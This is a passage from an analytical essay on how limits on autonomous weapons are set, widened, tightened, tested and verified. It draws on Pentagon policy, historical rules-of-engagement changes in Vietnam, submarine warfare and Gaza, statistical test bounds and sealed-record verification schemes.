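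The proposal is persuasive for software that sends orders directly to weapons. A force could buy the drones and the command program separately and test each, but never test them together. The program could then assign the wrong object to every drone, even if each drone correctly attacked the object it was assigned.

But CSIS also suggests a much broader definition, which would cover any agent in the military whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". A program that clears airspace or summarises intelligence can lead to a kill, and so can a digital map. Senior officials could therefore have to review every substantial update to such programs, which would leave them less time for software that actually chooses targets. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation considers the risk of escalation limited when software only supports decisions at human speed, although people may follow its advice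 without understanding it.

The Pentagon's present definition of an autonomous weapon arguably already covers a drone that attacks a tank chosen by a planning program. If no operator selected the tank, the drone and the program have together selected and engaged a target without an operator, wherever the software runs. The Pentagon could state this explicitly and require one review of the combined system, without classifying every planning tool as a weapon.

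Such a rule would still need a test of what counts as human selection. If a program proposes 600 targets an hour to one officer, the officer has six seconds for each and may be approving the program's choices unread, even though a person has formally selected every target. A limit on proposals per officer would address this, but it would also give up some of the speed that the software was meant to provide.

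The CSIS paper urges the Pentagon to start experimenting with autonomy in exercises now, because Russia is already learning from combat. It does not call for fewer autonomous weapons.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is preparing to buy autonomous systems in much larger numbers. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, according to CSIS.

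In early December 2026, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer is due to lead, was still only a project with a staff, an approved mission and deadlines. Vincent reported that the Pentagon planned to discuss the proposed powers with Congress by 31 December and to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. According to the National Law Review, the president can set up the command without new legislation but must notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate must confirm the commander. The budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need a new law. The project's leaders say the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass one.

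A Senate defence bill would authorise a similar command with its own budget and authority over operational tests, but more limited buying powers. The House version did not include this command. Putting one command in charge of both fielding and testing weapons could speed up the correction of faults found in exercises, but the officers responsible for fielding weapons quickly would also oversee the tests that might delay them.

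## Do commanders and governments widen the limits in war?

A limit that works despite jamming and constrains a trained controller can still fail because people change it. To show that they have widened a limit, we should compare records of it from before and after the change. The limit may concern the area, the class of target, the civilian harm a force will accept, or the rank of the officer who must approve an attack. The same comparison can detect tightening. A rise in civilian deaths doesn't prove that a limit was widened, because a force that makes twice as many attacks under the same rules will probably kill about twice as many civilians. A soldier who ignores a rule hasn't widened it either.

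### Free-fire zones and submarines

In Vietnam, US troops usually needed clearance from South Vietnamese officials before they fired, unless they were clearly defending themselves. They did not need it inside a "free-fire zone", according to Charlie Company's *Free-Fire Zone*, a page on a veterans' website. The site's list of rules, *The Rules of Engagement* (2020), adds that South Vietnamese authorities had to approve each zone beforehand. Declaring a zone therefore widened the limits on firing there by replacing many separate clearances with one given in advance.

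Sources disagree on whether the zones also widened the class of target. Troops assumed that civilians had left and anyone remaining was hostile. According to the veterans' site, commanders still had to obey the laws of war and the other rules of engagement. Simons, who covered the war for the Associated Press, argues in *Free Fire Zones* that the assumption was illegal, because civilians do not become targets by ignoring a warning to leave. Some villagers could not read the leaflets, and hurried evacuations left others behind. Authorising an autonomous weapon to attack anyone inside a geofence would rely on the same assumption, using the area in place of a target class.

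The Pentagon later added restrictions to the pocket cards it issued to commanders. For example, commanders could declare a village a free-fire zone only after removing its civilians. Simons says troops often ignored these rules, and cites an army lawyer who called them "radically ineffective". Software follows the instructions it is given, which is a real advantage over troops if the instructions are sound.

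Submarine warfare is a clearer case of widening the limits. Under the traditional rules, a submarine had to warn a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Obeying these rules was dangerous because a submarine is fragile on the surface, and in the First World War Britain armed merchant ships and disguised some warships as them. Germany declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone in February 1915 and began sinking merchant ships there without warning. It restricted these attacks after American protests, then lifted the restrictions in February 1917. The United States entered the war two months later, partly for this reason.

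The main naval powers, including the United States, reaffirmed the traditional rules in agreements of 1930 and 1936. On 7 December 1941, hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The order widened the permitted targets to practically any Japanese ship. Attacks of this kind had helped bring the United States into the previous war.

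### Gaza after 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led gunmen attacked Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking some 250 hostages. The New York Times later reviewed dozens of military documents and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and other sources to investigate how the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had changed their rules of engagement. Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims* summarises the investigation's findings. In earlier operations, officers approved most strikes only if they expected no civilian casualties. They sometimes accepted up to five, and rarely ten or more. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, an order allowed mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk.

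The order loosened the limits on accepted harm and the level of approval required. It also added lower-ranking militants as targets and let the military attack them at home among relatives and neighbours, according to AAP's *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*.

On 8 October a second order limited the total number of civilians that strikes could endanger to 500 a day. The military reportedly removed this limit two days later. Without it, 100 strikes could have endangered 2,000 people in a day while each stayed within the ceiling of 20. Israeli sources described the daily limit as a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, suggested that officers might have read it as a quota.

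The investigation also compared two attempts to kill Shaldan al-Najjar, a Palestinian Islamic Jihad commander. In 2014 the military warned the neighbours before striking his house, and everyone got out, including him. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning before striking a house he was visiting, and the strike killed him and 20 members of his extended family. The two strikes illustrate the change, but without the orders they would not be enough to establish it.

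The IDF told the newspaper that the rules had changed but that its forces had consistently acted within the law. It cited the scale of the attack, Hamas's use of human shields and the tunnels under Gaza. In a separate reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied assessing civilian harm by category, and the IDF (2024) says its procedures require a separate assessment for each strike. These statements are compatible with a ceiling of 20, since the ceiling can determine which officer may approve a strike, and that officer must still weigh the strike. The IDF also told the Guardian that policy "did not change during the course of the war", but this refers to who counts as a lawful target.

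Israeli veterans have since said that the rules allowed hundreds of civilian deaths to kill one Hamas member, according to Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* (2026). The New York Times found that senior officers had approved some strikes on Hamas leaders that each endangered more than 100 civilians, but the veterans' higher figure needs corroboration.

People set the ceiling of 20, but how much of the widening involved machines is disputed. The IDF used a tool called the Gospel to suggest possible targets and a database called Lavender to cross-reference intelligence on suspected militants. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) sets out the charge that Lavender's efficiency enabled mass killing from the air, and the IDF's answer that it is simply a database. The IDF says an analyst identifies every target and a commander approves every strike. Early press claims about Lavender relied on unnamed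 sources whose accounts Fortune (2024) could not verify.

A crude estimate of how many civilians are at risk can loosen a limit without any new order. AAP reports that the military often used mobile-phone activity, instead of extensive surveillance of a single building, to judge the risk to civilians. If such an estimate were half the true number, a limit of 20 civilians would permit a strike that endangered 40.

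| Case | Limit | Before | After | Who applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, free-fire zones | Approval | South Vietnamese officials cleared most fire | One approval covered the whole zone | People |
| US submarines, 1941 | Target class | Merchant ships protected unless they resisted or the crew was safe | Practically any Japanese ship | People |
| Gaza, October 2023 | Accepted civilian harm | Usually none, sometimes up to five | Up to 20 per strike | People, with software that helped find targets |

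These cases are strong evidence about the people who would set limits on a weapon that selects its own targets, though none of the cases involved such a weapon.

### Why people loosen limits

People notice the losses that a limit causes more easily than the harm it prevents. In the earlier example of missile launchers, the stricter class threshold spared 1.6 civilian vehicles on average but left 0.8 more launchers intact. If one of those launchers fires on a city, people will know about the attack, but they won't know which civilian vehicles the weapon would have hit under a looser threshold.

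Senator Barry Goldwater had the Vietnam rules of engagement printed in the Congressional Record and called it "absolutely unbelievable" that a defence secretary had imposed them. VVFH's *The Rules of Engagement in the 2nd Indochina War*, on a veterans' advocacy site, blames the rules for exposing pilots to danger and says that permission to strike a target in Laos took 15 days on average. Such complaints show that there was pressure to loosen the limits, but not that anyone gave way to it. The complaint about delay had some substance, because a mobile target rarely stays in one place for 15 days.

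Governments also justify wider limits by pointing to an enemy who seems less restrained. Germany justified its submarine zone as a reply to the British blockade, and the American order followed a surprise attack. The Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine cites adversaries' progress. Each side can make this argument about the other, and neither can easily check what limits the other has programmed into its weapons.

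Jamming gives commanders a more practical reason to loosen the limits. Suppose munitions must hold fire when they lose their radio link, and the enemy cuts the link on 80% of flights. Only one munition in five can attack. Letting the others attack without a link would increase the usable force fivefold without any new weapons. The pressure to allow this is greatest when links are lost most often, but without a link nobody can call off a mistaken attack.

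Software makes limits quick to change. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, infers that the IDF probably has a threshold for deciding whether a strike is warranted. If a program stores such a threshold as a number, somebody can lower it from 90% to 80% in seconds. Small changes also add up. If a commander lengthens a one-hour window by 25% after each failed mission, it will be more than nine hours long after ten failures.

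### When delay counts as a risk

Official incentives can also favour loosening limits. In a memorandum of 28 September 2026, Hegseth told the officials who approve counter-drone equipment to treat delays as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). He wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. According to ExecutiveGov, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If an official does not respond within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. A corrected version of 5 November calls each delay or denial a "risk of inaction" and requires officials to report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

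Under this system, an official who refuses a request creates a record immediately, while a mistaken approval may be discovered only after an accident, which is likely to make officials more willing to approve borderline requests. But delay can be dangerous. The Department of War says an inspector general found that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left critical installations exposed to drones. Some of the memorandum's changes also look harmless, such as not repeating a safety review when neither the system nor its use has changed.

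The memorandum speeds up the approval of equipment but does not widen any limit on the use of force. The Pentagon says it leaves the rules on operational use unchanged and does not authorise breaches of the law or compromises to public safety. The Pentagon's announcement is reproduced in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

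An earlier policy, signed in December 2025, did widen a limit. Previous rules had focused defensive action at the fence lines of military bases, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Task Force Issues New Counter-Drone Playbook*. The new policy lets commanders act against drones beyond the fence and counts unauthorised surveillance as a threat. The Department of War's fact sheet, *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, says the Pentagon intentionally avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria". However, the change applied at home, in peacetime, and to uncrewed targets. Federal agencies later signed an agreement to counter drones without compromising civilian safety (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*).

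The September memorandum would matter more if the Pentagon used it as a model for revising Directive 3000.09. An official who rejected a 24-hour window for an autonomous munition would then have to explain the delay to superiors, while one who accepted it might not have to explain anything. The Pentagon could correct this imbalance by requiring officials to give a signed reason for either decision.

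### Forces that tightened their limits

Armed forces also tighten limits during wars. From November 2023, the IDF halved the number of civilians that officers could put at risk in strikes on low-priority targets, although AAP reports that the rules remained far looser than before the war. If the earlier limit was 20, the new one was ten, twice the five that officers had sometimes accepted before.

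In early August 2026 the IDF made its chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, the only person who could authorise targeted killings in Gaza. Regional and division commanders had previously been able to do so, according to Israel National News' *Dramatic change in Gaza strike policy*. Troops could still act against immediate threats. *'Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage'* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that senior officers described a shift from aggressive pursuit to a more defensive posture. The reasons were mainly diplomatic. The order followed criticism from Egypt and Qatar and a call to halt the killings from the Peace Council, a body promoting a plan to end the war, according to *IDF chief limits Gaza strikes as military sets conditions for ceasefire proposal* (Weiss, 2026).

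The stricter rule lasted less than a month. By 27 August, after talks failed to produce a breakthrough, the head of Southern Command could again approve most strikes himself, according to World Israel News' *IDF reverses course on targeted killings in Gaza* (2026). Particularly sensitive operations still needed Zamir's approval.

Civilian deaths can also lead commanders to tighten limits. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on houses after several strikes had killed many civilians. The UN mission there attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2008 and 596 in 2009. The order covered only half of 2009, so it cannot explain the whole fall, but foreign troop numbers were rising, which would probably have increased deaths.

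After Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had run largely automatically, with crews trained to trust its software. The board recommended more operator involvement and control. The Patriot case is better evidence about autonomous weapons than the Vietnam or Gaza cases because the Patriot could fire by itself, but the recommendation does not show how crews operated the system afterwards.

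Commanders also have selfish reasons to avoid weapons they cannot predict, since a stray munition may hit their own troops. The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile took roughly half an hour to fly its full range of about 450 kilometres. A ship travelling at 30 knots moves about 28 kilometres in that time, so the missile might hit a different ship from the one the launching crew intended. Doubts about what it would hit probably contributed to its withdrawal in the 1990s, though the end of the Cold War had also removed most of its targets.

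Some limits have held even in brutal wars. Germany and Britain both had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War but did not use it against each other's armies. Fear of retaliation seems to explain much of this, because Japan did use gas in China, which could not respond with gas of its own. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though American commanders had advance authority to do so for years. Fear of retaliation will do much less to stop an army from lowering a class threshold, because the enemy can tell when gas is used against it but may never learn of a lowered threshold.

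### What it takes to undo a limit

Safeguards differ in how many people must agree to remove them, and how long that takes:

| Safeguard | What it takes to widen it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | One person with access, within seconds | A class threshold stored in software |
| Order | A commander with the authority, within hours or days | The daily limit in Gaza, removed after two days |
| Senior waiver | A request and the consent of a top official | The US waiver of senior review |
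| Law | A vote in the legislature, or formal notice under a treaty | Statutory limits on counter-drone action in the United States |
| Physical constraint | Modifying or replacing the weapon | A fuel tank that lasts half an hour |

The table's order is only approximate. Hegseth's August 2025 memo creating the counter-drone task force could not remove many of the obstacles to using such weapons at home, according to The War Zone's *New Pentagon Task Force Aims To Accelerate Drone Defense*. His September 2026 memo also left activities under the main counter-drone statute unchanged. But in 1941 a single naval order overrode an international agreement in hours, and nobody could stop it.

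Lawmakers can make a limit harder to abandon in wartime. Under the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, a state must give six months' notice before it leaves, and if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in 2025, while they were at peace. The clause gave them a reason to decide before a war rather than during one, but it did not keep them in the treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons could include a similar clause.

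Physical constraints are the hardest to remove quickly. A munition with fuel for half an hour cannot search for nine hours, whatever its software permits. But these constraints are crude, since limited fuel shortens the search without helping the weapon distinguish a clinic from a radar. A force that finds them inconvenient can also buy a different munition before the next war.

A limit that is easy to change can be useful. If a farmhouse becomes a clinic at nine, staff should be able to exclude it immediately. Designers can allow for this by making limits easy to tighten but hard to loosen. The crew in the valley could shrink the area or shorten the time window themselves, but the software would require a code from a higher headquarters to extend either. The headquarters could still give in to pressure, but at least two people would have to agree to loosen a limit.

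## How could anyone show that the limits hold?

Evidence that the limits hold may convince one audience and be useless to others, because each has access to different information. The force that fields a weapon can test it and read its software. A legislature or the public depends mostly on what that force records and releases. Another state may see only the wreckage and the pattern of attacks, and has good reason to doubt what the force claims.

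### Thirty thousand clean flights

Suppose testers fly a munition n times and it never breaks a limit. If each flight has a probability p of a breach, and the flights are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small values of p:

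**upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n**

After 300 flights without a breach, the breach rate could still be 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 flights without a breach, which would take more than eight years at ten a day. If one breach occurs, they need about 47,000 flights in total.

A weapon can easily fail this test even if it meets the standard. One with a true breach rate of 1 in 30,000, a third of the maximum allowed, has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 flights without a breach.

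The same arithmetic applies to the target class. In the example of the missile launchers, engineers had to reduce the misclassification rate to about 0.05%. To show that they had succeeded, they would have to test the software on about 6,000 different civilian vehicles without an error. If the software's mistakes depend mainly on the type of truck, 6,000 pictures of 60 trucks provide little more evidence than 60 trials.

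### What a simulator leaves out

A computer can simulate 30,000 missions far more quickly than anyone could fly them, including missions over a crowded town that would be too dangerous to fly as tests. But the bound then applies only to the breach rate in simulation. Suppose 1% of real missions involve wet snow on the sensor, which the programmers left out of the simulator, and the weapon breaks a limit on 5% of those missions. Its real breach rate is then at least 1 in 2,000, and no number of simulated missions will reveal that.

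Testers can check the simulator against real flights. If they use it to predict the position error and turning circle on 300 flights, and every prediction is accurate enough, they can be 95% confident that the simulator is wrong on fewer than 1% of flights in similar conditions. For a geofence, a formal proof about a runtime filter can also replace many trials, if tests confirm the proof's assumptions.

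A fault that occurs by chance on one flight in 10,000 may occur on every flight once an enemy discovers what triggers it. Testers therefore also need people who deliberately try to make the weapon fail, as the human pilot did with the X-62A's filter. If they can't, that is encouraging, but testers cannot use it to estimate how often the weapon would breach its limits in war, because an enemy may try something else.

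### Testing duties under the directive

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries", meaning opponents who change their methods in response to the weapon. The Department of Defense also requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". For example, a munition that stays inside the geofence when it flies alone could cross it while steering away from another munition.

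These duties apply no matter how the Pentagon buys the weapon. The directive assigns an under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it does not state what those thresholds are.

Each software update raises the question again because the earlier flights tested a different version. If engineers updated the whole controller every month, testers would need about 1,000 clean trials a day to repeat the 30,000-flight test for each version. The directive does not require them to repeat it. After a change, testers must check that critical safety features still work as well as before, using simulation and other automated tools "whenever feasible". They also look for new operating states, such as "searching", "diving" or "returning home".

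The Pentagon's operational test office can order more tests of any new or revised operating state. If an update changes how the weapon moves between states, for instance by letting a returning munition resume its search, the whole weapon may need testing again.

This works well for software written by hand. Retraining a neural network can change thousands of numbers without adding a state, so a list of states may not reveal that the weapon now behaves differently. A separate filter that engineers leave unchanged needs less retesting, though testers still have to check how it handles the new controller's commands.

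Engineers must also demonstrate that they can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. This is useful after a bad strike, but testers then have to keep up with the changes. Rules that took effect in September 2026 may help a little. They require a person to review changes that AI tools make to safety-critical functions, and developers to record which AI models and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Testers can use these records to trace where a change came from, but not to determine what it does in flight.

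After fielding, the service that owns the weapon must monitor whether changes in its design or surroundings call for more tests.

### A smaller test office

Much of this work depends on the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent Pentagon office that sets standards for realistic tests and for collecting data once a weapon is in service. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said a review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025).

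The office had recovered to 45 civilian posts by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). GAO's breakdown by area adds up to 89 civilian posts before the cut, while Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a total of 126. The number of weapons programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of the programmes no longer overseen had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, so the drop exaggerates the loss of scrutiny.

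The lost expertise may matter more for autonomous weapons. Staff told GAO that the office had gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing. The office also abolished two directorates, one of which had handled emerging technologies. By February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on a faster buying route, and staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid tests that the law requires. The directive still requires testing on these routes, but the services would largely be checking their own work.

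GAO found an increased risk of undocumented faults but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the staff cut might weaken second opinions without affecting safety, since the services still test their weapons. This is reasonable for faults that a service wants to find, such as a munition that keeps missing. But a service in a hurry has less reason to search for a breach of the limits that occurs once in 10,000 flights, and an outside tester is most useful for finding such breaches.

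Hegseth defended the wider drive for speed in November 2025 by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops can die because a weapon arrives late. In October 2026 the leaders of Project Agincourt, the effort to set up the Autonomous Warfare Command, wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems to buy in larger numbers. MeriTalk reported that their letter gave no start date for operational testing. The joint task force that deploys the systems is also expected to handle operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

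Combat is a realistic test, but it reveals hits more reliably than breaches of the limits. If a munition strikes a civilian truck, staff may record a success unless somebody examines the wreck.

### What Congress and the public could check

To find a breach, overseers need a log of each engagement that records the limits in force, the software version, the weapon's estimates of its position and the time, the class score, the sensor data, and every command that the filter blocked. They also need to compare the log with evidence from outside the weapon, such as the location of the crater, because a spoofed munition would log a position inside the geofence while striking outside it.

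The blocked commands show how much the controller depends on the filter, even when no breach occurs. If the filter blocked commands on one flight in 1,000 before an update and on one in 20 afterwards, the controller now depends on it much more.

None of this would reveal that someone had relaxed a limit, because the weapon would be operating within the new one. Overseers would need a dated history of the settings that records which officer made each change and why. Counts of mistaken strikes are a poor substitute because they vary by chance. A force that averages two a month will make four or more in about one month in seven, even if no limit has changed.

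A force has good reason not to publish its exact limits during a war, because the enemy could exploit them. It could instead show them to congressional committees in confidence and publish a yearly summary giving the number of engagements, the typical area and time window, and the number of confirmed breaches. The public could then learn, for example, that the typical window had grown from one hour to nine, without learning where any weapon had flown.

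Very little of this is public now. The Pentagon has said little about its reviews of specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). NDTV reports that the Pentagon updated its targeting doctrine in 2024 and 2026, but the latest public version dates from 2018. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the old and new rules.

By 31 July 2026 the test office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. In the letter from Senator Warren's office, the signatories, who oppose the staff cuts, call the removal an apparent attempt to avoid disclosure. The law they quote requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report, so Congress could still receive reports that the public cannot read.

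Senators Coons and Reed (2026) proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put requirements for the review and verification of autonomous weapons into law. Congress could also use such a law to require the yearly summary.

### A setting nobody can see from outside

Two munitions that look identical may carry geofences of one kilometre and 100 kilometres. The limit is a number in the weapon's memory, so a satellite cannot check it the way it can count missile silos. Even if a state let inspectors read the software, the owner could load a different version soon after they left, as Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible*.

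Other states can look for clues that a weapon operated by itself. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) suggests looking for reactions too fast for a human, more drones than operators could plausibly control, and evidence in the parts of crashed drones. Drones with no means of receiving commands, such as the later V2Us, probably operated by themselves.

Kallenborn also considers the lack of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a drone cannot act autonomously. That inference would be wrong for the Harpy, which was designed long before such chips existed. None of these clues shows what area or time window a commander set. Investigators might find those settings in a crashed drone's memory, unless its makers had encrypted the memory or fitted a self-destruct charge.

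States could verify some physical limits more easily. For example, inspectors can measure a fuel tank and calculate how long a munition can fly.

### Sealed records

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes checking attacks afterwards, because nobody can reliably inspect the limits in advance. Its treaty would require a person to select every target, with narrow exceptions for defence against incoming projectiles.

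Under Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander. Software then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash. A device that inspectors can examine, which Gubrud and Altmann call a "glass box", stores the hash with the time of the attack. A second box, on the weapon, records when the weapon fired.

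The state keeps the records, and an international organisation periodically collects the hashes. Months later, the organisation can choose an attack, at random or because it looks suspicious, and ask for the full record. If the record produces the same hash, nobody has changed it since the attack.

This would show whether a person chose the target, but an attack authorised in advance needs a different record. In the valley example, staff could seal an order listing the geofence, time window, target class and software version at eight, before launch. The commander could not then rewrite the limits to fit what happened, and inspectors could later compare the sealed order with the strike at 10.40. Inspectors would still need evidence that staff had loaded those limits into the munition.

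The munition's own log is harder to preserve. For weapons that destroy themselves, Altmann suggests sending the data to the control station immediately before the attack, but a munition without a communications link cannot do that. The sealed order would survive at the base, but inspectors would have to work out from the crater and other evidence whether the attack had complied with it.

A hash also cannot show that the original record was true. A state could stage the video or feed false data into the recorder, and Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically. Random checks are good at catching violations that appear in the records. If 1% of recorded attacks broke the rules, a check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if a state used unregistered weapons for its forbidden attacks, even checking every record would not reveal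 them.

Cost may be a larger obstacle than Altmann expects. He calls the cost negligible because forces already record attacks by remotely controlled weapons and the software for hashing exists. That is plausible for large drones that return to base, but Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones, according to Kallenborn. Inspectors could not check a glass box on every cheap drone that flies only once.

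The scheme also requires states to accept the rule it would enforce, and the treaty talks have not produced a binding rule. Altmann argued in 2024 that a ban was still possible because weapons that search a region for targets did not yet exist, so armed forces would not have to give up anything they strongly depended on. But the Harpy, which is such a weapon, had been on sale for decades by then, and its owners would have to give it up or negotiate an exception.

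States sometimes accept limits that nobody verifies. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre in Uppsala, analysed 128 arms-control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulated had no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. But those weapons cause distinctive injuries, whereas a munition leaves the same crater whether its geofence is small or too large.

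A country could try sealed records without waiting for a treaty. The Pentagon could seal each order before launch and send the hash to an auditor outside the chain of command, such as the Government Accountability Office. After a disputed strike, Congress could ask for the order and use the hash to check that nobody had altered it. This would not convince Russia or China, since an American auditor would hold the hashes, but it would make it much harder for officers to hide a widened limit from Congress.
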